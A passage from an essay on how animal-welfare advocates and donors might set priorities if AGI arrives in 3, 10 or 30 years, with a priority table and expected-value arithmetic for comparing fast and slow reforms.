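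### If AGI comes in 3, 10 or 30 years

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that AGI brings a rapid upheaval and that ordinary gains for farmed animals end when it arrives. A 30-year reform that starts next year would then bring 3, 10 or 30 years of benefit, depending on when AGI arrives, while one that starts in year 7 would bring 0, 4 or 24.

| Work | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
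|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunners and overdue pledges | Top priority | Strong | Strong |
| Farm campaigns that take 3 to 5 years | Mostly too late | Good if they start now | Strong |
| Laws that take effect in year 7 | Useful only if they outlast AGI | Weak unless they outlast AGI | Strong |
| Winning support for wild animals among decision-makers and AI companies | Urgent | Urgent | Useful, with time to do it carefully |
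| Field data and measures of welfare | Only the quickest projects | High priority | High priority |
| Ecosystem models | Leave to AI | Mostly leave to AI | Start now |
| Large interventions in ecosystems | Wait | Wait | Test small ones first |

If AGI were three years away, even the rodent contraceptives would probably come too late. Graham thinks there would be little chance of transforming wild animals' lives before then, so advocates should concentrate on making sure animals benefit from what AI can do afterwards. That favours talking to the public and to AI developers over training doctoral students, some of whom would not finish their degrees in time.

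Ten years is long enough to collect useful data, and perhaps to have a rodent contraceptive in use for a few years. For people who expect AGI within 20 years but are unsure what will follow, Graham recommends a mix of research that helps animals directly, research that helps the field grow, and research that prepares the field to use AI. People who also strongly expect AGI to make an academic field irrelevant should drop the research aimed at growing it.

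If AGI is 30 years away, a field that takes 20 years to establish, as Graham estimates, could help animals for a decade before AGI arrives. Slow legal campaigns would also regain most of their value, and a charity that had spent its reserves on quick results might regret it. If there were no prospect of AGI at all, Graham would very likely make modelling a priority.

A donor who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can weight the three cases by their probability. If she thinks they are equally likely, the reform that starts next year is worth 14.3 years on average and the one that starts in year 7 is worth 9.3. The slower reform is then better if it helps more than about one and a half times as many animals for the same money. Most of its value comes from the case in which AGI is 30 years away, so she should judge it mainly by how well it would do if the world stays fairly ordinary for decades.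 If she instead gives the three-year case an 80% chance and the other two 10% each, the values fall to 6.4 and 2.8 years, and the slower reform has to help more than about 2.3 times as many animals to be the better choice.
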